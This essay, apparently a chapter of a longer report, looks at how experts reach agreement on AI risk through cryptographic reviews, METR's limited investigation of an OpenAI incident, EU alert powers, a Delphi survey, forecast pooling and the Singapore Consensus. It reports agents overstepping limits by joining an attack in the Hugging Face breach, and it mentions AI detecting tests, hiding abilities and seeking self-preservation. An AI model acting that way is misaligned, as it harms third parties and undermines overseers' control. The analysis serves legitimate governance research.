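*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), a review published on 1 December for the security firm Trail of Bits, also found that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. Two days later NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said that it had assessed the research and remained confident in its standards, and urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the move to them. NIST was defending its own choices, but Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that it had already picked a backup standard, built on different mathematics, in case those choices proved wrong.

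### Why the cryptographers agreed so quickly

They had a precise question: how much computation the attack needs against systems whose exact sizes NIST has published. Cryptographers already measure security this way, so nobody had to negotiate a definition, whereas people still negotiate what "loss of control" means. The field is also small enough that a group of 21 can include many of its leading specialists.

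Basis Desk's *Anthropic Lattice Cryptanalysis* (2026) reported that the results were verified in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step of a proof. Reviewers therefore did not have to spend the two weeks looking for a mistake in the theorem. But the check could not show whether someone would soon find a better attack. The group had to judge that itself, and it gave no probability.

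Perhaps the most important reason is that the advice hardly depended on that judgement. A quantum computer far smaller than the new attack requires could break existing systems, so moving away from them makes sense whether or not the attack improves. Members who disagreed about whether it would improve could still sign the same recommendations. The document does not record whether any of them disagreed, or whether all 21 approved the text.

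The evidence for a second set of discoveries has been kept secret. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now protecting the internet. They said these were unrelated to the lattice papers and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose, but did not name the affected systems. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that the experts who could explain the problem were staying quiet, and argued that cryptographers should be briefed and free to talk. Secrecy may be right until organisations have replaced the weak systems, because publishing a method would also help attackers, but in the meantime outsiders cannot check the companies' claim that there is no immediate threat to the public.

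### What the reviewers disclosed about their access

The main objection to all these reviews is that the company under review controls the evidence. METR disclosed the most about its terms, so its critics had plenty to work with:

- OpenAI set the dates, and METR agreed to seven questions, one of them added by OpenAI. The questions did not cover the safeguards, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the breach was part of a wider pattern.
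- OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the investigation. It allowed METR to print only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in a private version.
- METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.
- The investigators could not run the main model involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

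They also admitted that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

A commenter on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong wrote that the report "would not have been called independent in any other industry". That is too harsh about the findings. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted, and the report is unflattering to the company, since it describes hundreds of agents joining an attack. After METR pointed out gaps in the roughly 285 transcripts it had first received, OpenAI also invited the team back and supplied nearly 1,200, which led to substantial revisions.

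The commenter's criticism of the scope is stronger, because the excluded questions are the ones on which OpenAI had the most to lose. OpenAI answered several of them in its own report, but METR did not see that report before publication and had agreed not to check its claims. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* noted that METR had never presented its work as a full investigation of the causes. METR wants such investigations for the most serious incidents, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

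The cryptographers disclosed far less. Their assessment gives the date Anthropic shared its results, but not which members received them or on what terms, nor whether Anthropic paid anyone or commented on the draft. It also omits members' interests, although one member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, helped design the schemes behind both standards. These omissions would be easy to fix. They matter less than they would have in the OpenAI case, because Anthropic published the papers and any cryptographer could check the group's reasoning, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can check the agents' transcripts.

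The UN panel did not need a company's permission, but its work had the same gaps as the material that the companies and METR had published. METR's investigation had excluded training, so the panel had to rely on OpenAI's own disclosures and on research about other models to support its concern about the subject.

### A legal route in the European Union

Governments can reduce this dependence by compelling companies to cooperate. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI about the breach. Article 90 of the EU's AI Act lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the European Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel can also send an alert if it suspects that a model meets the legal test for "systemic risk", which brings stricter duties.

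The panel has to give the facts and reasons behind an alert. The Commission may then demand documents from the company, evaluate the model, and ask for access to the source code. It can appoint panel members to do the evaluation. These reviewers would not need the company's invitation and could ask questions it would rather avoid. The Commission does not have to act on an alert, and it can open an inquiry without one.

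It is unclear whether the panel has ever sent an alert. The breach would also have been a difficult first case, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI described the model that mainly drove the attack as an internal prototype it had never intended to release.

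## Surveys, Delphi studies and forecasts in place of a committee

A panel like the EU's has to agree on what to tell the Commission. Researchers can skip that step by asking experts separately and publishing the answers, as they did for the polar ice sheets after the IPCC could not agree on a figure. They can then report disagreement as numbers rather than in vague wording. But they still have to choose the experts, write the questions and combine the answers, and each of these choices can change the result.

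### A Delphi study of 24 risks

A Delphi study is a survey in rounds. Experts answer alone, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway everyone else, and later rounds let people correct answers that came from misreading a question.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries. The team emailed people from its own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and let anyone volunteer through a public form. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Of the 826 invitations the team could track, 163 (20%) led to a completed survey.

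The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, but each rated the severity only of those they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic, so 10 points on "catastrophic" meant a 10% chance of catastrophe. They did this twice, first assuming that nobody took further measures against AI risks, and then assuming that governments and companies took "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones. They also used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable various groups and industries were to each risk, and how responsible each group was for addressing it.

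The first round took place in September 2025. In October the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings and the anonymous reasons for them, and in November they repeated the exercise. A total of 214 people finished all three rounds. To save them time, the researchers filled in each person's earlier answers, which also made it easy to leave those answers unchanged.

Saeri and colleagues counted a vulnerability or responsibility rating as a consensus only if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were equal to it. If the answers of 100 experts had a median of 4, at least 90 had to be 3, 4 or 5, and at least 61 had to be 4. This definition is much clearer than the UN panel's "broad consensus". The experts generally rated AI users and the public as most vulnerable, and general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators,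 as most responsible.

They agreed most at the top of the scale, where 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings met the rule, compared with 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. The scale may explain part of this, because answers can spread in both directions around 3 but only downwards from 5.

Saeri and colleagues did not apply a consensus rule to severity. They averaged the experts' probabilities instead. These were the five risks with the highest average severity:

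| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition to build AI quickly | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

These five risks are almost tied, with average severity ratings from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5. When the experts could choose three top concerns from all 24 risks, only 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice.

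Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% average chance of causing a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against using these figures to calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe, because they did not ask about the combined chance and the risks are probably correlated. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the result would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The categories also overlap, so an AI system that helped somebody make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

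"Catastrophic" also had a broad definition, which was more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. A cyberattack that killed nobody would count if it caused more than $100 billion in losses. Forecasting tournaments that required far more deaths, such as 800 million, produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. An official who compared the two sets of figures without reading the definitions might think the experts disagreed much more than they did.

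The researchers admit several other limits. Their experts were specialists in AI risk with no tested record as forecasters, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. About 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America. The scale had no option for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The survey also did not ask which countermeasures would work, so a government could use it to decide which risks to worry about but would need other evidence to choose a response.

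Saeri and colleagues describe the experts' disagreement about vulnerability as largely factual and their disagreement about responsibility as largely a matter of values. On severity, the experts differed most over how likely catastrophe was, especially for risks with no historical record, and they still disagreed about this after three rounds.

The study was not especially quick either, coming out seven months after the last round. At the rates the UN panel reported, the length of tasks AI can handle would grow two- to three-fold in that time.

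### What an average hides

Suppose three experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 5% and 40%. The mean is 15.3% and the median is 5%. A third method converts each probability into odds (1% is 1 to 99), multiplies the odds together and takes the cube root:

(1/99 × 5/95 × 40/60)^(1/3) ≈ 0.071

Converting back gives 0.071/1.071, or 6.6%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that this geometric mean of the odds is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. Changing one answer at a time shows how differently the three methods behave:

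| The three answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 40% | 15.3% | 5% | 6.6% |
| 1%, 5%, 80% | 28.7% | 5% | 11.4% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 40% | 15.0% | 5% | 1.5% |
| 5%, 5%, 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A policymaker given only the mean, about one in seven, could mistake it for the typical expert's view, although none of the experts holds that view and most of the figure comes from one person. The median hides that person's alarm, because it would be the same if all three had said 5%. The geometric mean gives the alarmed expert some influence, but one extremely confident sceptic can pull it close to zero. None of the three figures shows what the 40% expert knows or assumes that the others don't, which is the most useful thing for the policymaker to ask.

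The choice of method matters for the Delphi study because Saeri and colleagues compared means with a 10% threshold. In the example, the mean is above that threshold and the other two figures are below it. With medians, fewer than 18 risks might have reached 10%. Other researchers can check this because Saeri and colleagues published their data.

No pooling method always works best. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) compares several and finds that the geometric mean is exactly right in some cases, such as when two experts report the same evidence. But if two experts have independent reasons for doubt, the group should be more doubtful than either expert alone. Some researchers therefore "extremize" the result by multiplying the average log-odds by a number greater than 1, which has improved scores in forecasting tournaments. Doubling the log-odds in the example, however, would turn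 6.6% into 0.5%, which is a dangerous change to a catastrophe estimate unless somebody has checked how much evidence the experts share.

A single expert's probability can also hide how much the expert doesn't know. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, asks readers to imagine a six-sided die when they have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, and as many as four could. Someone asked for a single probability of rolling a star might reasonably say one in three, but a listener could not tell how much of that estimate came from ignorance.

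Lohn recommends that policymakers also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. In a study he cites, a sceptical group put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. He shows that the two groups could, in principle, see equally strong evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. The answers would still be guesses, as he admits, but asking the questions takes almost no effort and could show an official what kind of research would help.

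### The forecasting record

Researchers can check forecasts about AI progress much sooner than forecasts of disaster. The best-known early test was the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together specialists and generalist superforecasters. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with fellow specialists or fellow superforecasters, and finally debated in mixed groups.

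By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had on average given the actual results a 9.7% chance, and specialists 24.6%.

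The specialists were more accurate on some subjects, but over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a good reason to pool opinions on questions like these.

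The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a continuing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It recruited over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, and asks them new questions every month. Repeating a question shows whether opinions have changed, which a single report cannot do. In spring 2026 the institute repeated a question from the previous summer about AI's impact by 2040, and both the experts and the superforecasters expected a larger impact than before.

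Even this panel struggled to keep up. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the median expert forecast that the longest software task AI could complete 80% of the time would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If the length doubled every seven months, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

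Todd (2026), *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, is the broadest recent scoring of AI forecasts, covering 18 months of them as of October. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and company leaders expected it to be slightly faster. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

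Benjamin Todd also underestimated AI progress, although he was more optimistic about AI than most. He expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He thinks he underestimated it partly because AI had begun improving faster in 2024 and he was unsure whether the faster trend would last.

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and forecasters look more accurate in other evidence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025; the actual score was 40.7%. The median was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, but fairly close on most of the other tests. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Forecasters seem to go wrong mainly about AI's abilities,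 and by more over longer periods.

AI forecasters may not fix this. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a margin too small to be meaningful, so a government can now get good forecasts on ordinary questions quickly. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. It also reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what would happen if a government adopted a particular policy. Those are often the questions officials most need answered.

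### Why near-term scores say little about disasters

An official who planned around the median forecast in 2025 would probably have prepared for new AI abilities too late. Officials would be wise to treat forecast dates as more likely late than early, or to use conditional advice, which doesn't depend on predicting the year.

Raising every estimate of danger by the same amount would be a mistake, because harm doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to AI's abilities. Readers also can't use the tournament's scores to decide whose estimates of danger to trust, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks.

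The absence of a disaster also does little to show which expert is right. Suppose one expert gives a catastrophe by 2030 a 1% chance, another gives it 10%, and an official thinks each is equally likely to be right. If those five years pass without a catastrophe, the first expert's chance of being right should rise only from 50% to 52% (0.99/(0.99 + 0.90)), even though the two estimates differ tenfold. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence for the second expert, but by then the advice would be too late.

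Quoting only one group's figure adds to the confusion. Saeri and colleagues cite the 2022 tournament for the specialists' estimate of a roughly 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century. Lohn cites the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. A reader who saw only one of these works would miss an eightfold disagreement between the two groups.

### Why the experts disagree

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side in the tournament substantially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will soon show whether they are right. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future,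 and they overestimated how worried others were.

The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, and described the project in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. According to Lohn, the concerned group found it significant that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones to extinction, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. The sceptics distrusted such arguments and thought that sweeping changes usually happen slowly. New test results won't easily settle a dispute about how far to trust a long chain of reasoning.

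Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with AI safety concepts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and found two clusters of opinion. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off. The other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name for the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas.

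Field concludes that better explanations of the basic concepts could help. They might, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so their worry may have come before their knowledge. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers who replied came from a single fellowship. The tournament is also a reason to doubt that explanation alone would change many minds.

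Even so, 77% of the experts Field surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so experts can agree that a risk should be studied even when they disagree about its size.

### Two attempts to reach agreement at conferences

In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani, who also co-wrote the California report, proposed that the leading AI research conference help scientists work out what they agree on. Writing before the UN created its panel, he argued that plenty of people produced evidence and that the *International AI Safety Report* summarised it well, but that nobody had a proper process for forming a consensus.

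NeurIPS is large enough to host a consensus process, since more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. Bommasani thinks the government summits on AI are too political. In 2023 the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, urged the summits to address the full range of AI risks, and in 2025 her successor, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity instead. Bommasani would borrow several practices from the IPCC, including open nominations, discussion instead of votes, standard terms for uncertainty and published dissent.

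One weakness of Bommasani's proposal is that AI companies help fund NeurIPS, and their employees attend in large numbers and hold some of its leadership positions. He thinks the conference can manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. But those rules mostly keep reviewers away from particular papers, and they would do little about an industry with a stake in the whole subject.

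The other weakness is the respondents' expertise. Most of the people Field contacted had published at NeurIPS, and many who answered barely knew the main ideas in AI safety. Similar researchers gave the 2054 forecast. NeurIPS researchers would be well placed to settle narrow technical questions, such as whether a test can reliably detect a model that is hiding its abilities, but they would have much less authority on how likely a catastrophe is or what the law should require.

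The Singapore Consensus avoids the hardest of these questions. Singapore hosted the first meeting in April 2025 and a second on 18 and 19 May 2026. The resulting report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), came out in July with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, all taking part as individuals. Few other documents on AI safety have support from people at so many competing companies.

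They agreed on what researchers should study, and the report is, in its own words, "not a policy document". The 2025 edition covered how to assess risks, build safer systems and control them after release. The 2026 edition added a fourth area, helping society withstand failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It also newly emphasised models that anyone can download and AI that can recognise when people are testing it. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving them no more access than they need and ensuring people can interrupt them.

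This kind of agreement is easier because participants don't have to give up much. People who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and people who put it at 25% can both want better tests, and two competing companies can both benefit from the results. A research agency could still use the list to plan its grants. But the list is long, and Casper and Mindermann don't estimate how much each project would reduce the danger, so an agency that can afford only three projects would have to set its own priorities. Casper and Mindermann also report a "high level of expert agreement" without giving a count like the Delphi study's.

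The participants also overlap with those of the other reports. Yoshua Bengio, who leads both the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel, sits on the Singapore steering committee. Stephen Casper, one of the lead writers, is a co-author of the Delphi study. Agreement among the four is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be.

Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, better research might not have stopped OpenAI's staff from letting the test continue after an alert.
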